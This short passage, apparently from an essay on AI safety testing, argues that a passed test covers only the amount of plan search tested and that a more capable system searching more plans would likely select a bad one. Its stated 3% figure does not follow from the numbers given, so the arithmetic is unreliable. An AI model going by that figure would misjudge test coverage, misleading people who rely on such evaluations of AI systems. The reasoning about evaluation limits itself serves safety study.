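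A pass also applies only to the amount of search tested. If 1 plan in 100 million is bad, the 300 repetitions have about a 3% chance of revealing one. A later version of the system that considers a billion plans would choose a bad one almost every time, even if its goal and concepts hadn't changed.
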